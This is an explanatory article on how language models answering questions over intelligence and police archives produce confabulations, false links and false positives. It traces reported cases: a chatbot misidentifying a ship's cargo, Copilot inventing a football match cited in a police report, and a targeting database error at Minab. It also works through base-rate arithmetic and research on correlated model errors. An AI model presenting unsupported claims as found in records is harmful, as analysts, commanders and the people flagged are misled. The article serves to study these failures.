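# False positives and confabulation when language models answer questions over intelligence archives

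## How an analyst questions an archive through a language model

Analysts in intelligence services and police forces search *archives*, which are large stores of intercepted calls and messages, reports from officers and informants, images, and data the agencies have bought or seized. Analysts used to search by keyword, name or phone number and read whatever came back. In the past few years, agencies have begun to use language models to answer questions from these records. The analyst types a question in ordinary language, software picks out some records, and the model reads them and writes an answer.

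A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next words in a passage. This lets it summarise, translate and answer questions. It produces accurate summaries and fluent inventions by the same procedure, and readers can seldom tell them apart by the wording.

*AI and Expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes how decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service that can collect and process what they cannot. When a model reads the archive for the analyst, it adds another delegation, and the analyst must now judge work that nobody in the office did.

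### One question, from intercept to report

Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, said an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met, instead of using older search tools and gathering the scattered records by hand. He was speaking to reporters for +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Suppose an analyst asks whether two invented men, Yuri Melnik and Thomas Keller, have ever met.

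The answer depends first on what the agency collected. If it tapped Keller's phone for three months in 2024 and bought location data for one city, the archive will have no record of a meeting in another city in 2022. An analyst can therefore conclude that the archive contains no record of a meeting, but not that they never met.

Melnik speaks Russian, so one program then transcribes his calls and another translates the text into English. His surname is also the ordinary Russian word for a miller. A translation program might turn "Melnik will be at the station at six" into a sentence about a miller, and a later search for his name would miss it. Such mistakes look like evidence when they reach the language model. The Aspen Institute (2024) noted that the CIA uses AI for triage, transcription and translation, and that the agency's chatbot summarises material that AI workflows have produced.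 In the Israeli case, +972 Magazine reported that smaller models already turn spoken Arabic into Hebrew, and that commanders who know no Arabic choose suspects from the result. These commanders cannot check a translation against the recording.

Indexing makes the text searchable. Software splits records into passages and tags them with names, dates and places. It usually also computes a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning, so that a question about a meeting can turn up a passage about "coffee with T." The hard part is *entity resolution*, the task of deciding whether two records concern the same person or thing. Yuri Melnik, Iouri Melnyk and the "Y. Melnik" on a phone contract may be one man or several. Every *link*, meaning a claimed relation between two people, places, accounts or events, depends on such decisions, which software may have made months before anyone asked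 the question.

*Retrieval* is the step that selects which records the model will read. In the simplest design, software runs a single search built from the question and passes the best-scoring passages to the model, which writes its answer from them. An agent is a language model that runs its own searches. It issues a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query, repeating this until it produces an answer. An agent that finds Keller's hotel booking can then look for records of Melnik's phone near the hotel that night, which a single search on the two names would probably never find. It can also pick up the wrong Melnik in the second search and run ten more searches on him.

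The model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages and from what it learned in training, and nothing in the procedure ensures that a record supports each sentence. If the passages do not settle the question, the right output is *abstention*, a statement that the archive does not answer it. Goshen warned that the answers of these "probabilistic models" often make no sense. An analyst will notice nonsense, so it is a smaller problem than a plausible invention, such as a dinner in Vienna that fits everything else in the file, which is much harder to notice.

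Most systems attach citations to their answers. When the CIA announced its chatbot in 2023, Randy Nixon, who ran the agency's open-source division, promised answers that were "also sourced", ExecutiveGov reported. A citation gives the analyst a record to check, but the record may not support the sentence, and it often derives from an earlier source. *Provenance* is the recorded path from a statement back to its source. For an intercepted call, it runs from the English text to the Russian transcript, to the recording, and finally to the speaker, who may have been boasting or lying.

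At this point the analyst decides whether to open the records. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it leaves out. ExecutiveGov reported that Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, said a human will always need to "double-, triple-check" what models put out. He was speaking about compliance with the law. The rule is sound, but checking takes time, and the main reason for having the tool is to save time. A sensible analyst would treat most answers as a *lead*, a result that justifies further inquiry but no action against anyone.

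The finished report then goes to people who never saw the search. Agencies have sourcing rules for such reports, but much of the reasoning is left out. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, what normally gets lost includes the alternative hypotheses, the weighing of source biases, and the contingencies the analyst set against one another. The piece argues that AI tools make it easy to record every step and deliver an auditable log with the conclusion. That could well be right for an agent, whose searches are simple to log. If nobody keeps the log, the reader of "Melnik met Keller in Vienna in March" is worse off than before, because there may be no analyst who remembers why the sentence is there.

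### Five ways for the answer to be wrong

When a language model answers questions over an archive, errors arise at different steps, and different checks catch them. People tend to call every bad answer a hallucination, but that term is too coarse to distinguish these errors.

| Error | What the archive holds | What the answer states |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated statement | Hotel records for both men in Vienna on 14 March | They had dinner together on 14 March. No record mentions a dinner. |
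| False link | A report that a Yuri Melnik born in 1971 met Keller | The Yuri Melnik under investigation, born in 1984, met Keller. |
| Correct match to an innocent person | Good records of four meetings | They met four times. This is true: Melnik is Keller's dentist. |
| True report of a bad record | An informant's 2019 account of a meeting, which the informant later withdrew | They met in 2019. |
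| Missed record | A recording of the two men together, under the spelling "Melnyk" | The archive contains no sign of a meeting. |

A *confabulation* is a statement that the model presents as found in the archive, or as following from it, but that the records do not support. This error is the easiest to catch if the analyst checks the records, because the hotel records mention no dinner.

Checking the cited record is much less likely to expose a false link than a confabulation, because the report of the meeting exists, the citation is accurate, and a man named Yuri Melnik did meet Keller. The analyst has to compare birth dates or another detail that distinguishes the two men, and the archive may not contain one. A false link is also a confabulation when the model itself joins the two men's records. But if indexing software had already merged them, the model reported its input accurately, and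 switching to a better model won't correct the error.

In the dentist example, the system has worked correctly. Every record is genuine and every sentence is true, so a more accurate model would produce the same result. Only the purpose of the meetings would clear Melnik, and an agency that collects call data and locations may not know it. With the withdrawn informant report, the model's summary is correct but the report itself is unreliable, and this shows up only if the withdrawal is recorded where the analyst or the retrieval step will find it.

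The opposite error is a missed record. When the model misses the record of a meeting and reports that there was none, its answer has no citation for the analyst to check. An agency can measure how often this happens only by asking questions whose answers it already knows from other sources. These known answers are called the *ground truth*.

The harm an error does depends on how the agency uses the answers. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the most pressing issue in the West Bank was not necessarily accuracy but the scale of arrests. Several said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months without charge or trial and can be extended. When the threshold is that low, a true answer about an innocent man can lead to his detention as easily as a false one.

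### Terms for counting errors

A *false positive* is a person, object or event that a system wrongly flags as what the analyst is looking for. If the analyst is looking for members of a smuggling ring that Keller runs, the Melniks in the false link and dentist examples both become false positives, and the man whose dinner the model made up may become one too.

Four more terms are easiest to explain with numbers. Suppose a system searches 1,000 travellers for drug couriers and flags 20. Five of the 20 are couriers, and none of the other 980 travellers are.

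- The *base rate*, the share of real cases in the population before anyone looks at evidence, is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%.
- The *false positive rate*, the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags, is 15 in 995, or about 1.5%.
- The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 5 in 20, or 25%.

Three out of four flagged travellers are innocent, even though the system wrongly flags only 1.5% of innocent travellers. An official who hears the 1.5% figure may conclude that a flagged traveller is almost certainly a courier. This mistake is called *base-rate neglect*, which means judging how likely a case is from the evidence alone and ignoring how rare such cases are.

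An analyst may ask about Melnik and Keller, presumably with some reason to be interested in them, or may ask which people in a city behave like couriers, which means starting with everybody there. *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, a November 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that AI is pushing agencies towards the second kind of question, from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, and compares the change to a move from spearfishing to trawling. If that is correct, base rates in ordinary use will fall, and the share of flagged people who are innocent will tend to rise even if the software gets no worse.

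### Why agencies want these tools

The agencies' case for using language models rests mostly on the volume of data and the need for translation. Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described "ever greater volumes, velocity and variety of data" in a May 2026 lecture. According to the full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), she added that GCHQ is embedding frontier AI in its operations to translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks faster than ever before". The NSA's cybersecurity chief similarly said in September that tasks that take days or weeks will go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

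This argument has merit, because nobody reads most of what a large agency collects, and an unread intercept is also a missed record. The fair comparison is with the keyword searches and overworked linguists the model would replace, which also mistake different people for the same person and miss relevant ones. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, told +972 Magazine that such a tool might detect threats that humans would miss, but that it also "risks drawing false connections and faulty conclusions". Judging whether the benefit outweighs the risk requires error rates for the old and new methods on the same questions, which Keast-Butler's lecture does not include.

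### What is publicly known about use

The CIA's Osiris is the best documented early system. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. It ran on unclassified data that was public or for sale, wrote annotated summaries, and had a chatbot for follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that Osiris was the only widely used large language model the agency had disclosed. He called it a home run, but also advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". He was describing the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

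On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and planned to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these would draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's professional standards, though Ellis said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement, but Defense One does not quote Ellis saying this. It is confirmed that AI generated a report, but unclear what the report was about or whether an analyst checked it before it went out.

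The Pentagon's GenAI.mil has far more users. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, according to an official news item (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By 9 February 2026, more than a million personnel were using GenAI.mil (Harper, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*, 2026). By April, staff had used it to create 100,000 agents (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026).

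In a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, promised three million staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". It gave officials 30 days to establish "exploitation pathways" for intelligence data. It also listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" should be removed, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The department's digital and AI office, CDAO, now describes GenAI.mil as available at classified levels as well. There is no public information on which intelligence archives, if any, staff can question through it.

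Officials have confirmed little about the NSA's use of language models beyond its ambition to use them. In a talk covered by GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, Kosiba said "we want access to all models" and that the aim was to help analysts without replacing them.

The case closest to the question about Melnik and Keller is that of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine and its partners reported that the unit had built a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations because commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. One source put the training data at about 100 billion words of Arabic. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an officer who presented himself as the project's lead had described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. Sources said a key benefit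 would be its ability to "answer questions" about specific individuals. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The army replied that any use of such technology involves a rigorous process led by professionals. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army did not answer the Guardian's questions about how the unit would prevent inaccuracies.

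The public knows least about British agencies, partly because they are exempt from freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the long account of the group's November 2026 research, cites a 2024 statement in which the then heads of MI6 and the CIA said they used AI for summarisation and to find "key information in a sea of data". That statement and Keast-Butler's lecture are roughly all the official confirmation the group found of analysts' tools. The group also found that the agencies can probably map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, but it is open about having extrapolated this from leaked documents, procurement notices, police practice and what other countries do. It therefore remains only a reasonable guess that British agencies use relationship mapping, the function that would tell an analyst whether Melnik had met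 Keller.

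## Two false intelligence reports traced step by step

In two known cases, a false answer from a language model went into an official report, and people in authority acted on the report or came close to doing so. One case concerned a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, and the other concerned visiting supporters at a football match in Birmingham in autumn 2025. The ship case is closer to querying an archive, because the chatbot drew on secret intercepts, but everything known about it comes from unnamed people. The Birmingham case involved an ordinary office AI assistant and is much better documented, because members of parliament and police inspectors questioned the people responsible.

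### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had information about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, the command's branch in Hawaii, and Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst there.

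The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret government signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it round the military.

American forces, then at war with Iran, began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, "officials dug deeper into the report", according to CNN as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped to generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding.

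Retellings differ on who found the error. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that AI had generated the report. This looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence, in which the analyst put the report together. The difference matters because an analyst who rechecks his own work could catch an error well before officials have to look again with aircraft in the air. Nobody has said publicly what made the officials look. It may have been a routine step before any boarding, or one person's doubt.

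The evidence for all this is thin. CNN had four unnamed sources, and the other outlets' versions go back to the same four people, so they add no corroboration. A single source supplied both of the most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second is a judgement about what China would have done. There is no official confirmation or denial. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story writes that it declined to comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

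### What the chatbot may have got wrong

It is not public whether the model invented a fact or drew a bad inference from real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the manifest listed forty crates of steel valves.

- The model may have written that the valves were centrifuge parts when no record described them that way. This would be a confabulation, and anyone who opened the manifest would have seen it.
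- It may have confused the buyer with a company of a similar name that appears in an intercept about nuclear purchasing. This would be a false link, and a checker would have needed the company's address or registration to expose it.
- It may have reasoned that such valves can be used in uranium enrichment, that the region was at war over a nuclear programme, and that the cargo was therefore nuclear. Every fact in that chain could be true. The mistake would lie in ignoring how many valves go to refineries and dairies.

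CNN reported that the chatbot inaccurately identified the material. That wording best fits the first of these possibilities but does not rule out the others. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so an outsider cannot compare the chatbot's answer with the cargo.

According to Ynet, it was also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, and a former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products. Since the answer drew on secret intercepts, either the analyst pasted them in or the tool could search government databases itself. If the tool ran the search, the error may have started when it retrieved intercepts about a different ship.

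### Why the report looked sound

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers had decent grounds for trusting the format, because a person who writes the source lines and confidence statements by hand has to look at the sources at least once. A language model can produce the same format in seconds, whatever the content. It can also drop a hedge while reformatting. If the first answer called the cargo "consistent with" nuclear use, the formatted version may have stated that use as fact, though nobody has reported what the first answer said.

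The public account describes no requirement for anyone between the analyst and the wider military to open the manifest. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and its staff to use appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

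Boarding a Chinese ship is a grave step, and officials looked hard before taking it. Most reports don't get that scrutiny, because few lead to anything as conspicuous. A false statement that one man met another might stay in his file, where the next analyst or model would find it and cite it. I therefore give little weight to the argument that the present arrangements worked because officials were careful in this case and nobody was hurt.

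### The football match in Birmingham

Birmingham's Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Whether the Israeli club's supporters could attend depended on a safety advisory group, which the city council convenes for sports events. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The force at first planned for the visiting supporters to come. It changed its mind after looking into the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) identifies as the key factor in the ban.

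The committee's report and a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*) let readers follow the claims by date. In British policing, the gold commander sets the strategy for an operation and the silver commander plans how to carry it out.

- **1 October.** An officer discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away.
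- **7 October.** The silver commander briefed the safety group aloud. Cooke found this briefing materially accurate, apart from a colleague's remark about the number of Palestinian flags burned.
- **9 and 10 October.** The group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the visitors out. The gold commander replied with a letter that described the Amsterdam disorder as organised and aimed at Muslim communities. Some of the letter's information came from an AI search.
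- **16 October.** After another spoken briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors, the group advised that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets.
- **24 October.** Following public criticism, the group met again for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration". The police gave it a longer written report, with the errors from the letter and several new ones.

One of the new errors was a football match that never took place. The report gave Maccabi's most recent game in Britain as a European tie against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The opponent, competition and date made the match look real. An interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

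The claims about Amsterdam were harder to spot because most had some basis in real events. Cooke compared them with what Dutch commanders told the inspectors and with official Dutch reports.

| Claim in the police report of 24 October | What the Dutch sources contain |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | They deployed 1,200. They recalled mentioning 5,000 to the British force as the figure for an Israeli national team match in Paris. |
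| Maccabi supporters threw innocent people into the river. | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group. |
| They committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers. | There is one report of an assault on one driver. Attackers also damaged other taxis and scooters. |
| Several police officers suffered injuries. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

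Copilot was not responsible for all of this. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key Amsterdam claims began as a Copilot query, but it does not list which. The former chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption". Here a person seems to have made the same kind of false link, by attaching a number from Paris to Amsterdam. The canal story describes a real event but reverses the victim and the attackers, which either a person or a model could have done. When such claims appear together in one police document, a reader cannot tell which came from a machine.

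### How much the AI errors mattered

The false match cannot have caused the ban, because it first appeared eight days after the group decided. But the Amsterdam claims reached the chair before the decision, and Cooke notes that the commanders would have had them in mind on 16 October, even though that day's briefing did not include them. The police also had real grounds for concern, including high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match.

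Cooke's main finding was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and believe evidence that fits an existing view. It affected both what the police told the safety group and how strongly they put it. The committee agreed, and concluded that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban. The group twice asked for more justification, and each time the police supplied more detail and more mistakes. This matters when judging Copilot's role, because a general assistant will nearly always produce another paragraph when asked. If the police had been trying to find out whether the visitors were dangerous, they would have had more reason to call Amsterdam again.

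Several people could have stopped the false claims. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation did not help prepare the written report. The silver commander wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The safety group did not question it, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record. On 1 December Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, quoted at length to the committee from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the police account, but said in the same session that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

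The safety group trusted what it read because it thought it was the work of police officers. In experiments on automation bias, by contrast, people usually know that a machine is advising them.

### The denials

The Sunday Times obtained the written report in November and asked the Dutch police about it, who said they did not recognise parts of it. The committee then asked Guildford about the West Ham match. On 1 December Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was involved. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee that it had in fact come from Copilot.

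The committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it deliberately. Officers had used Copilot without authorisation and had not at first told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. Guildford has since retired. The delay is worrying for anyone who has to rely on such reports. One sentence had no provenance, and the force twice guessed where it came from. It took six weeks after the committee first asked to give a correct account, even though the author, the document and the computers were all in its own building.

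The officers were using Copilot as a general assistant, not querying a closed archive of police records, so the case does not show how often an archive system invents things. A system that had to cite a stored record for every sentence might well not have produced the West Ham match, since no genuine record of it could exist. But the Birmingham error was easy to check, because anyone with a phone could have looked up the fixture. Few people can open a secret intercept, and those who can may not be the ones reading the report.

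### The school in Minab

The known errors in the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in late February 2026 differed in kind from those in these cases, although the strike is often mentioned alongside them. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, the US had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

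The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. The building was a false positive before any language model existed that could have read about it, and a model that summarised the entry faithfully would have reported a naval facility. In the terms used for Melnik and Keller, this is a true report of a bad record and a missed record, the 2019 note.

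The part a model played is unknown. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting software, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, also reports that Claude and similar tools flagged potential targets for commanders. Neither report establishes that a model picked the school. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* notes that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. They may be right, but human error does not rule out a contribution from software. A person can leave a record out of date, and software can then put that record in front of a commander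 faster than anyone can question it.

It is also unclear whether anyone questioned it. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder could not say whether Central Command had taken this step, and Military Times described people still waiting for an official answer on whether a human had verified the target.

Minab is also the best argument for better search tools. Some targeting experts hope software could compare target lists with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. A model might have found the 2019 note if it could have searched both the target database and the analyst's tool, but the two were not connected.

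### What an earlier check would have cost

Nobody has published figures on the checks that might have caught these errors sooner, but the time they would have taken can be roughly estimated. Looking up the West Ham match in a fixture list would have taken about a minute. Checking the Amsterdam claims would have meant emailing the draft to the Dutch commanders and waiting perhaps a day. Policing the Aston Villa match cost about £2 million even without the visiting supporters.

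A second analyst could probably have read the ship's manifest and the relevant intercepts in an hour or two, though exposing a false link might have taken longer. For Minab, the time needed depends on the number of targets. If comparing one target with a recent image and a public map takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. That is a heavy workload on the first day of a war, but a small one if the military does it in the months before.

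| | Chinese ship | West Midlands Police | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | A chatbot misidentified the cargo; how is not public | Copilot supplied a match that never took place and some false claims about Amsterdam | The target database still listed a school as a naval facility |
| What made it look reliable | The standard format of an intelligence report | Precise details, real events behind many claims, and the authority of the police | An entry in the official database |
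| Checks it passed | Circulation within the military and the planning of a boarding | Senior police approval and the safety advisory group | Several reviews of the building; whether vetting took place is unknown |
| What caught it | Officials who looked again just before the boarding | A newspaper's questions to the Dutch police, then parliament and the inspectorate | Nothing before the strike |
| Cost of an earlier check | An hour or two of a second analyst's time, more for a false link | A minute for the match, about a day for Amsterdam | About ten minutes per target |

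## Estimating how many hits will be false

A system that flags everyone in a city who behaves like a courier may return thousands of names, whereas the false reports about the ship and the football match each rested on a few claims that somebody could have checked. Before acting on any of the names, an analyst needs to estimate roughly how many are wrong. This requires the base rate, the false positive rate, and the *detection rate*, which is the share of real cases that the system flags.

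### Counting the people

Suppose an agency searches its records on 10 million people, of whom 100 belong to a smuggling network. The system flags 99% of the members and 0.1% of everyone else.

- Of the 100 members, it flags 99.
- Of the 9,999,900 other people, it flags about 10,000.
- The agency therefore has about 10,100 *hits*, or flagged people, and about 1% of them are members.

If the agency runs the same system on 1,000 contacts of a known suspect, 10 of whom are members, it will probably flag all 10 and about one of the other 990. About 91% of the hits will then be members. The share is higher than before because 1 person in 100 is now a member, rather than 1 in 100,000.

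### The same sum as a formula

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Write p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. The rule then gives the formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses for rare events:

positive predictive value = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

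The numerator is the share of the population that is both real and flagged, and the denominator is the total share flagged. With p = 0.00001, d = 0.99 and f = 0.001, the result is 0.0098, so about 1% of hits are real.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after a hit are the odds before the search multiplied by d/f, which statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and in the example it is 990 for both searches. Among the 10 million, a hit raises the odds of membership from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Among the contacts, it raises them from 99 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. With a ratio of 990, half the hits are real when about 1 person in 1,000 is a real case, a figure that can be compared with any proposed search.

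Because only the ratio and the base rate matter, very different systems can produce about the same share of false hits. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, a piece on airline passenger data by the campaign group epicenter.works, describes a hypothetical city of one million with 100 terrorists and a system that errs 1% of the time. The system produces 99 true hits and 9,999 false ones. The false positive rate is ten times higher than in the smuggling example and the population is ten times smaller, so again about 1% of hits are real.

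A likelihood ratio of 990 is generous. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot fabricated references in academic papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of those GPT-5.1 flags are fabricated, and the rest are false alarms. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabrications, but under 3% of their flags were correct because they also flagged so many genuine references. A high detection rate alone is therefore no reason to trust a flag. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and newer models may well do better.

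Buyers often can't do this calculation from what a developer publishes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major validation studies of tools that label defendants as high risk for violence typically report AUC but rarely the positive predictive value. AUC measures how well a tool ranks real cases above innocent ones. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when nearly all of a tool's flags are wrong.

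### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows exactly how many smugglers a city has. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating the result over a plausible range of base rates. Here are the results for the two searches over such a range, with the detection and false positive rates unchanged.

| People searched | Real cases | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
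|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million residents | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million residents | 100 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 million residents | 1,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 contacts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 contacts | 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 contacts | 100 | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Even if the guess is off by a factor of ten, most hits in the large search are still false. The guess matters more in the small search, where it can change the chance that a hit is true from about 50% to nearly 100%.

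The false positive rate also depends on who is searched. A developer may measure a rate of 0.1% on the general public, but a suspect's innocent contacts are more likely to be flagged because they phone the suspect, visit the same places and know the same people, which are the patterns the system is designed to detect. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, it produces about 50 false hits among the 1,000 contacts, and the share of hits that are real falls from 91% to 17%. The agency would have to measure the rate on people like those it plans to search.

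### Adding a second check

Suppose an agency rechecks its 10,100 hits with a second system that has the same rates, and that the two systems' errors are independent. An innocent person flagged by the first system is then no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. The second system passes 98 of the 99 true hits and 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so about 91% of the remaining hits are real.

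If the errors are not independent, most of that gain disappears. Suppose half the false hits pass the second check. The agency is left with 98 true hits and 5,000 false ones, so about 2% of the hits are real. A developer who tested the second system alone on the whole population could still truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of false hits that pass the second check | False hits left | Share of remaining hits that are real |
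|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |

Anyone deciding whether to buy a second check should ask how many of the first system's false hits it passes, because its accuracy on fresh cases doesn't measure this.

A second check can also throw away real cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a language model that reviewed alerts from a system for detecting computer attacks and decided which ones a human analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence it was given included an attack. If a second check did the same with the smuggling hits, it would leave roughly 1,000 false hits and 47 to 64 true ones. About 5% of the remaining hits would be real, and the agency would have lost a third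 to a half of the network.

### Why a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

An error in a record affects every model that reads it. If indexing software has merged the records of the two Yuri Melniks, every model will repeat the false link. Many models also share much of their training text, so they tend to give the same wrong answers.

Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check. The model picks words partly at random, so repeating a question can expose a random slip, but a misunderstanding usually comes back each time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which participants put hard multiple-choice science questions to models 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller trial of 48 questions with ten runs each, 36% of the newer Claude Opus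 4.7's consistent answers were wrong. These questions are deliberately difficult, and a model would make fewer errors reading a hotel bill. But an analyst is most likely to ask again when the case is hard, so the warning about agreement still applies.

Asking a model to review its own answer has a similar weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) followed ten agents that checked their work on computer tasks almost every time. The errors they reported were real about 93% of the time, but many wrong results passed the check. An agent's warning about its own answer is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of a warning doesn't show that the answer is right.

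Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. The more accurate the two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, so better models may not solve the problem.

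More recent work also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

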